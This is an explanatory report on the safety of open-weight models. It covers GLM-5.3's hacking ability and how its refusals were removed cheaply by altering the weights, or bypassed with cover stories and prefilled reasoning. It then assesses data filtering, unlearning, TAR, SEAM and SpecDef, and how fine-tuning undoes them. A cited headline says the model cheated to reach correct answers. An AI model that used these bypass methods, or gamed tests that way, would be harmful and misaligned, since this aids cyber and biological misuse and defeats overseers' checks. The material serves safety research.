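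An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned publicly known Chrome flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These were single sessions run by experts, who may have known better than a novice where to point the model and when to step in.

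### Refusals before and after alteration

In its released form, GLM-5.3 declined more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes that rate as on a par with Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic then altered the weights and repeated three standard tests. The refusal rate fell to about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6%, probably the average of the three, and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. Removing most of the refusals thus had little effect on ability, as one would expect if refusal training mainly affects which requests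 a model answers.

The alteration took about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI processor) and cost roughly $4,400. Vonk and ITmedia report these figures for GLM-5.3, but Tom's Hardware attributes them to the Flash version. In a footnote that Vonk cites, Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU hours, or about three days on eight processors, at a cost of about $1,200.

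Most users of an altered model would not need to alter it themselves, because one person can do the work and share the result. Several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

Testers could also get past the refusals without altering the weights. Anthropic placed the model in a simulated world, asked it to carry out an attack, and ran each variant 50 times. The model refused a plain request. When the testers presented the attack as an authorised security exercise, it went ahead in 64% of runs. When they wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning, the rate rose to 92%. The version with altered weights went ahead in every run.

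Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But only the cover-story attack allows a direct comparison, because Anthropic's API does not let customers write the model's reasoning, and customers never have the weights to alter. The result therefore supports the case for hosting more than it shows that Anthropic trains better refusals.

An honest company can get some of the same protection by running the official version of GLM-5.3 behind its own API. Its customers cannot alter the weights, and the company can prevent them from writing the model's reasoning. The cover story would still work, so the company would also need a filter.

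### Anthropic's interest and the independent tests

Vonk, who often argues for running models privately, points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and profits if readers take its report as proof that closed models are better. He also questions Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", because Z.ai says it spent the two-week delay on safety evaluation and hardening. Both companies' accounts can be true if the safeguards existed but were easy to remove. Anthropic's wording is still too strong for the released version, which refused most plainly harmful requests.

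CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own claim.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different assessment.

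The model Irregular tested still had its refusal training, yet it refused none of the 13 tasks. Anthropic's tests found a refusal rate of over 90%, but they used plainly harmful requests, while Irregular set technical work in simulated networks. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may not detect an attack presented as a series of engineering problems. If so, some attackers would not need to alter the model.

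Irregular's work does not replicate Anthropic's alteration, and the exact refusal rates and costs still come only from Anthropic's own tests. The general finding is easier to believe because outside developers altered the same model within days and the Financial Times altered an older one. Z.ai did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about Irregular's report, and Kumari, ITmedia and Tom's Hardware include no reply from Z.ai in their accounts of Anthropic's report.

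### Hardware costs and benefits to defenders

The main argument against alarm is that few people can run such a large model. Tom's Hardware suggests using a cluster of eight Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. It calculates that producing 100 million tokens at 100 tokens a second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It concludes that expense may be the biggest obstacle for attackers.

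This probably overstates the cost. Tom's Hardware also estimates that the eight-hour, $20.40 session with GLM-5.3-Flash used between 100 million and 300 million tokens. Even the lower figure is about 3,500 tokens a second, 35 times the speed used in the cost calculation. Most of those tokens were probably code and earlier results that the model read, which processors handle much faster than new text. Eight hours on the rented cluster would cost about $240. The full model would be slower than Flash, and many attempts fail, so a real attack could cost several times as much. That would deter a casual user but not an organised criminal group.

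Some users can avoid the hardware. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (Fame Systems, 2026) reports that by 8 September a startup was selling API access to its own altered version of GLM-5.3. The startup advertises the model for offensive security work and does not offer the weights for download. Because it hosts the model, it could check its customers and keep records, so a careful attacker might prefer to rent processors and run a private copy.

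The benefit to defenders is harder to weigh. Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainers, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. Defenders whom Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 offers somewhat similar abilities to defenders whom no American company has approved, and an altered copy would keep working on an investigation even if the material looked malicious.

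However, attackers got the same abilities at the same time. They can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and wait for users to install it. Mythos Preview's restricted release had given defenders a head start of several months, and publishing GLM-5.3's weights ended much of that advantage.

A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to put more effort into securing computer systems. This advice is sensible for GLM-5.3 but less persuasive for unreleased models, because delaying their release can still give defenders a head start.

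## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Anthropic could remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars because the abilities they blocked were still in the weights. Some developers instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing certain documents before training, which is called training-data filtering. This safeguard is built into the model, so it doesn't depend on the cooperation of the person who runs it.

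### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

An attacker can undo refusal training just by making the model willing to answer. But if the model never learned the subject, its answers will still be wrong. The attacker then has to teach it the subject, which takes documents that contain the facts, someone who can tell good documents from bad, and much more training.

The timing matters because models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, draws the same contrast, describing refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge.

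### How the filter works

The most detailed public test comes from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to produce models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, expert-selected science that is fairly harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge.

The first pass is a blocklist search, which takes little enough computation to run on every document using ordinary processors. The researchers had a language model go through 15,231 papers on the target subject and pick out technical terms that rarely occur in general writing. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. Software then searched the roughly 410 million web documents in the training set for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed.

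A classifier examines what the blocklist has flagged, because a harmless page, such as a hospital notice about covering coughs, can mention pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, ModernBERT, on about 198,000 labelled texts. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other kinds of text. The classifier scores a long document in pieces, and the whole document is removed if any piece scores above a threshold. They set the threshold at about 1%, so they removed some documents even though the classifier rated them very probably harmless.

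The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, because random web pages would have reduced the amount of science in the training data. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included many scientific papers.

They compared two versions of the filter. The strong one skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak one filtered the first stage the same way but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

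The weak filter added 0.61% to the computing needed for training, and filtering with the classifier in both stages added 0.83%. About half of that 0.83% came from generating examples for the classifier. A developer does this only once, so filtering would probably add a smaller percentage for a larger model.

In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. The strong filter therefore discarded many harmless biology documents.

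### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biothreat proxy knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of the original test right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing the options.

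| Model | Biothreat proxy test, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy test, options scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing on the harder version, but they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version. The researchers suspect that the models still exploit patterns in the answer options. They also checked whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with the format. Training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each, so the gap between them seems to reflect a lack of knowledge.

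Filtering barely changed general ability. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, mostly because of a single reading test. The unfiltered model scored 47% on that test in one set of results and 52% in another, so the higher average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

The claim that filtering has no side effects does not cover virology or medical genetics, which the test of harmless biology left out because they overlap with the subject of the filter. The blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and the name of an HIV drug. A hospital running its own model might well need some of what the filter removed, and these tests would not detect the loss.

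### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about biothreat proxy subjects. This is a demanding test of the safeguard because the WMDP-Bio questions were drawn from the same collection of papers. The runs lasted up to 10,000 steps and used about 305 million tokens. In each step, the weights are adjusted once after a batch of examples.

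The researchers compared the filtered models with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up. Earlier research had found it among the most tamper-resistant of the methods that developers apply after pretraining, which generally fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted tampering for more than ten times as long as the post-training defences. They also did better in every kind of tampering test except one, in which the attackers altered the model's internal calculations directly and then gave it multiple-choice questions.

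The difference also appeared without an attack. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biothreat test unchanged. This helps honest operators, because a law firm that trains a filtered model on its own documents, for example, cannot accidentally bring back virology that the model never learned.

Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% as many as the models were trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount, and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they think dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

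This argument is reasonable for a lone attacker with little training in biology, whom such safeguards are most likely to stop. It is weaker for a capable group. The papers in the collection came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the expense lay in selecting them and writing questions, not in obtaining secret information. As with refusals, one person can alter a copy of the model and share it with everyone else. The researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result.

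The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 150 million tokens from the highest-scoring documents that the filter had removed. This taught the model less than the same number of tokens from WMDP papers did. They acknowledge that an attacker with everything the filter had removed would probably do better.

Another experiment went beyond filtering by adding false biology to the training data, in the hope that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. The false text brought no convincing improvement and sometimes raised the models' scores on the biothreat test. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess.

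### Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments

Anthropic has tested filtering on models of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had first removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

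(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

By the same calculation, the multiple-choice scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models fell by 42% with the strong filter and 50% with the weak one. The two experiments agree fairly well, given that they used different questions and Anthropic's covered more kinds of weapon. Anthropic's model also showed no significant loss on tests of prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary science. But Anthropic's researchers did not try to fine-tune the knowledge back in, so their result is evidence that filtering reduces knowledge, but not of how long the reduction lasts.

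OpenAI found much less benefit from filtering. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of what attackers could do with gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered the model's training data with a tool it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

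The most likely explanation is that removing half of a dataset is very different from removing all of it, because the same fact usually appears in many documents. Suppose 20 documents contain a particular fact and each is removed or kept independently of the others. If the developer removes half of the documents at random, the chance that all 20 disappear is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A filter that catches 98% of them removes all 20 about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%). The second figure is optimistic because real filters miss documents in clusters, for instance when people discuss a subject in slang, but the contrast would remain even if the figures changed considerably.

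OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled than the other two. Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues each compared models that differed in little besides their training data. OpenAI compared two separate products, so other differences between them could have hidden a modest effect. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss extensively after pretraining, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* had no comparable training. Casper and colleagues take the conflicting results as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it. They complain that the documents published with new models often omit how much data the developer removed.

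Wallace and colleagues point out one way their result might be good news. If halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. That is plausible, but it would mean the model already had most of the knowledge the extra data could provide.

The OpenAI result is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering. It is better evidence that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data tells us little about what knowledge a model contains. AISI notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering, but that their current methods, and how well they work, are not public. AISI's researchers rank curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. They helped to run *Deep Ignorance*, so their ranking is not independent support for its findings.

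### Filtering larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 34 times as many. Even the unfiltered model in the study scored only 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the field, Casper called the study a proof of concept. A larger model might be able to reconstruct a missing subject from the fragments that a filter leaves behind, which would make filtering less effective as models grew.

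*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests the opposite, that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least over the range of sizes tested. The researchers removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This figure measures how well the filter kept medical knowledge out, but not how hard it would be to put back.

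Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested both. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, as ordinary language models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights and use filtering as the safeguard. For example, ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data.

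The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Without filtering, the largest model's predictions about viral mutations scored 0.196 higher than the smallest model's, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. With filtering, the difference was only 0.071, so the filter removed most of the improvement that came from increasing model size. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally with size.

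Most of the loss, however, was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and that the unfiltered models handled best. For the family that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. An average over all viruses can therefore make the filter look effective even when it has little effect on some of the viruses that people worry about.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) to recover its ability to predict viral sequences, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for a model with 650 million parameters. Even for the largest model, recovery cost only about $80. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or around 5,700 exaFLOPs for the largest model, so recovery took less than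 half a percent of the compute used in the original training.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the relevant data. They read *Deep Ignorance* as showing that the lost knowledge takes up to 10,000 steps to recover, while O'Brien and colleagues describe the same result as resistance for up to 10,000 steps. Both descriptions are fair, and they differ mainly in whether they compare filtering with weaker safeguards or with an attacker's resources.

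The protein result probably overstates how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge to a filtered language model. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus, while knowledge about weapons is scattered through text of uneven quality. No published test has yet compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a language model near the frontier and then tried to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered one.

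### Knowledge supplied by a search or a document

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it never learned in training if a user pastes a paper containing them into the conversation or connects the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another model had written from the abstracts of scientific papers. In the closed-book version, the filtered models saw only the question. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract containing the answer, and they did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model handles a subject, wherever the information comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstract, every safeguard they tried failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

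This makes filtering much less effective against anyone with a private copy. A hosted service can screen search results before the model reads them, but a malicious user running their own copy chooses both the search tool and the documents. Models are increasingly able to browse the web, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do so.

The open-book test makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice, though, because each abstract contained the answer to its question. Someone planning a weapon would have to know which questions to ask, find documents that answer them, and notice when two sources disagree. A model trained on the subject can help with all of this, and can also explain why an experiment failed when no paper describes the failure. Filtering probably reduces this kind of help more than it reduces help with simple look-up, but the multiple-choice tests in these studies cannot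 confirm that.

The value of a filter therefore depends on how hard the knowledge is to find elsewhere. Filtering does little to keep people from facts that a competent search would turn up in minutes, but those facts add little marginal risk anyway. It should help more with knowledge that is obscure, scattered or unwritten.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work for technical knowledge but not for tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, which had trained one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They scored each model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1.

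| Condition | Unfiltered model | Model filtered for toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt containing examples of compliance | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| After fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered one when nobody was trying to misuse it, but it was easier to make it misbehave by giving it examples. Fine-tuning affected both models about equally. Both are very small, and the researchers warn that large models may not behave the same way.

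O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can find most dangerous technical knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model needs no special facts to be abusive, so it can learn this behaviour from novels, news reports and arguments, and a few examples are enough for it to adopt the tone. The group that trained the models had suggested that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies but not of scientific knowledge. They call their explanation speculation, though it fits the available results.

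Casper and colleagues observe that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering has produced durable safeguards, while filtering out a narrow topic within a field has not. This may be because a model can work out much of a narrow topic from the rest of the field. But a broad filter also removes more of the knowledge that legitimate users want.

That problem is worst in cybersecurity. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and both learn from the same manuals, code and bug reports. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. *Deep Ignorance* does not help answer it, because the researchers trained their classifier to treat documents about hacking as harmless so that the filter would target only biology.

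Filtering the pretraining text may also miss skills that a model learns later. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to training after the base stage. If that is right, such a filter would not have prevented the jump in hacking ability. A developer could leave attack exercises out of the later training, but a model that practises writing and debugging software probably learns much of the same skill.

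One possible compromise is to keep the knowledge but make it removable. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine knowledge of a subject to a small set of the model's parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for trusted users. A hospital or security team might get the complete version through a hosted service, but would then depend on the developer again.

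### When the filter is wrong

A training-data filter is hard to correct, unlike a host's query filter. A developer may not discover a gap until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the whole model again. Training each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 high-end processors. A frontier model takes far longer, which makes it tempting to release the flawed model rather than retrain it.

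Testing a filter before training is only a limited guide to how well it will work. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate but was too expensive to run on the entire training set. They filtered the set with a much smaller fine-tuned classifier instead and, in one variant, had a classifier with written instructions check the documents it flagged. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers discovered the problem only by training a model, and they think real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the test.

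Filters also have to handle languages and formats their designers did not plan for. *Deep Ignorance* used English text, while developers of large models train on many languages and often on images. A list of English terms would miss a Russian laboratory manual or a photographed page. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filtering.

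The developer also has to decide before training starts what counts as dangerous. If a new threat emerges after release, the developer can filter out the relevant data only for the next model. One developer's filtering has a limited effect unless others do the same, because an attacker who finds that one open-weight model lacks virology knowledge can download another whose developer did not filter.

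## Training methods meant to resist modification

Filtering happens before training, so a developer who discovers dangerous knowledge in a finished model would have to retrain the model from scratch to filter it out. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer trains the finished model a little more to remove the knowledge. Ordinary unlearning is undone when someone else fine-tunes the model, and several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

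### Unlearning

Developers usually need two collections of text for unlearning. The forget set covers the subject they want to remove, such as research on dangerous viruses. The retain set represents what the model should still be able to do. The simplest method trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well:

objective = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

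Training minimizes this total, and a larger λ better protects the model's ordinary abilities. The method can easily do too much damage, because there is no limit to how badly a model can predict a text.

Other methods change the model's activations. RMU, published with the WMDP tests, trains a model so that dangerous text produces activations resembling random noise. RepNoise does much the same with harmful questions and answers.

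RMU looks effective as long as nobody modifies the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on other subjects fell by only 1.5 points. They then fine-tuned the model in 26 different ways, and biology accuracy rose to 64.9% on average. Casper and colleagues report that the best unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of such fine-tuning.

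### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which starts with a model that has already gone through unlearning. The developer simulates a fine-tuning attack, checks what the attacked model can do, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is to find the weights, θ, that minimise:

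λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over many such attacks. L_TR is large when the attacked model still handles the dangerous subject well, and L_retain is large when the model has lost ordinary ability. The two λs set the balance between these terms, and for biology the researchers used 4 and 1. The first term measures harm in the model an attacker would end up with, whereas ordinary unlearning measures it only in the model the developer releases.

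In each round of training, the researchers copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. They then run the attacked copy on a sample of dangerous text and calculate L_TR and its gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. They repeat this with other simulated attacks and average the gradients. Next they run the unattacked model on ordinary text and calculate the gradient of L_retain. This loss has two parts, the usual error in predicting the text and the distance between the model's activations and those it had before the first round. They multiply each gradient by its λ, add the two, adjust the unattacked model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the combined loss, and discard the attacked copies. The biology experiment used 750 rounds.

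The training method relies on an approximation. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would require tracing its influence through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computing. The researchers instead treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. They assume that if a change to the attacked copy makes it safer, making the same change to the original before the attack will also leave the attacked copy safer.

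The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss shot up in the first few steps of each simulated attack and then quickly came down again, so the attacker lost very little time. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, p, over the possible next tokens:

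H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the model picks tokens at random. After enough rounds with entropy as the measure, the simulated attacks made no progress at any of their 64 steps.

The published results for TAR are much better than those for unlearning alone. After the same 26 attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 64.9% for RMU. On chemistry and cybersecurity, it stayed within four points of random guessing. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

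The 35.2% is an average over 26 attacks, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. The average would have been about the same if four attacks had fully restored the model's knowledge and the other 22 had restored none. Tamirisa and colleagues say the protection was less reliable against methods that train a small add-on to the model and against learning rates they had not simulated.

### SEAM: making the attack destroy the model

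TAR tries to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let the fine-tuning go ahead but arrange for it to ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, depends on the gradients of two losses. Suppose g_a is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's step moves the weights by −η × g_a, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To a close approximation, the step changes the ordinary loss by:

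change in ordinary loss ≈ −η × (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and the step makes the model better at both tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients by minimising the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

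Wang and colleagues add two terms. One is an unlearning loss on harmful answers, which moves the model further from what the attacker wants, so the attack takes more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model on refusals written by GPT-4o to keep it stable during the rest of the training. To minimise the cosine exactly, they would need to know how each part of the gradient responds to each weight, and a model with 7 billion weights has about 49 billion billion such pairs. They instead estimate the effect by calculating the gradients, shifting the weights slightly and calculating the gradients again. SEAM needs only 500 training steps, with 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones.

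Wang and colleagues report that attacks with little data and small learning rates left the model mostly harmless, while heavier attacks made it useless. They call this a no-win situation for the attacker, but that is fair only if every kind of attack ends in one of these two ways, because someone who ruins a copy can try again with the original download. The formula above holds only for small steps near the released weights. The gradients change as the weights move, so SEAM cannot guarantee that they stay opposed throughout a long attack. In the main tests, the attack data came from the same collection as the harmful examples used in training, though the individual examples were different. An attacker with another kind of material might do better.

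### Spectral deformation: making training break down

Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced spectral deformation in 2025 as a way to obstruct fine-tuning without changing what a model does. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the method and proves that a capable attacker can undo it.

The method exploits a basic limit on learning rates. If the steps are too large, the weights overshoot and the model breaks down. The largest safe learning rate is roughly 1/L, where L measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. A sharper curve therefore requires smaller steps and more of them. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the most efficient training method of this kind is certain to bring the error below ε after about this many steps:

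steps = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Making L 10,000 times larger increases the number of steps about a hundredfold. In practice, the attacker reaches a stricter limit first, because rounding erases very small changes to the weights. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth.

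It is possible to increase L without changing the model's answers. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 3 in two stages, first by 3 and then by 1. If training raises the second number by 0.0001, the overall multiplier barely changes, from 3 to 3.0003. If the stages instead multiply by 30,000 and then by 0.0001, the overall multiplier is still 3, but the same small change to the second number doubles it to 6. Training becomes dangerously sensitive to small changes, although a user would notice no difference.

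A layer's weights stretch its input by different amounts in different directions, and singular values measure those amounts. The SpecDef algorithm multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a chosen factor, then inserts extra layers that shrink the same directions back. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, scores on ordinary tests changed by at most one point.

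Rosati and colleagues used an unlearning method called ELM to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, then applied SpecDef with a factor of 10,000 and tried to fine-tune the knowledge back in. At all five learning rates tested, the model collapsed within about 13 steps on average. They count a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled.

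Factors that are too small can help the attacker. When researchers trained an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, it took 293 steps to pass their threshold for harmfulness. With a factor of 1,000, the runs ended after about 33 steps on average, and the average harmfulness was higher than before, even though at least one of the three runs collapsed. The researchers had expected this, because a more sensitive model also learns faster as long as training stays stable. Even with a factor of 10,000, some runs survived at four of the five learning rates. With a factor of a million, all of them collapsed.

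The main limit is mathematical. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo the effect by making the model larger and spreading the distortion over the extra layers. If M is the largest singular value, a model with k times as many layers can reduce it to:

M^(1/k)

Tripling the number of layers, for instance, reduces a value of a million to 100. The defender can freely choose an enormous factor, but the attacker's work grows much more slowly than the factor. In a test with one protected layer, the attacker needed two extra layers to overcome a factor of a million and three to overcome a factor of a billion.

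When the researchers protected every layer of a small model with 360 million parameters, the attack required more computing resources. The attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger for a factor of 100,000 and about ten times larger for a factor of 10 million. At the larger factor, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time for each step nearly tripled. Those increases are manageable with such a small model, but few individuals could afford to make a model with hundreds of billions of parameters ten times larger. However, Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef does not hide its changes, and an attacker who recognises them could reverse them with fewer resources.

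Rosati and colleagues argue that the proof applies to every safeguard that works by slowing down fine-tuning. In principle, a defender could also look for weights from which training cannot escape, or start the model further from the attacker's goal. They consider the first approach unpromising because such weights are rare and hard to find, and the second because a pretrained model is already close to most of what anyone would want to teach it. Their conclusion depends on some technical assumptions about the network, which they say the usual designs satisfy.

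SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, harmful or not. A hospital could run a protected model but not adapt it to its own records. That may be acceptable to an operator who wants to use the model as released, and it prevents anyone from weakening the safeguards by accident. Most people who choose open weights in order to adapt them would need a different model.

### What outside testers found

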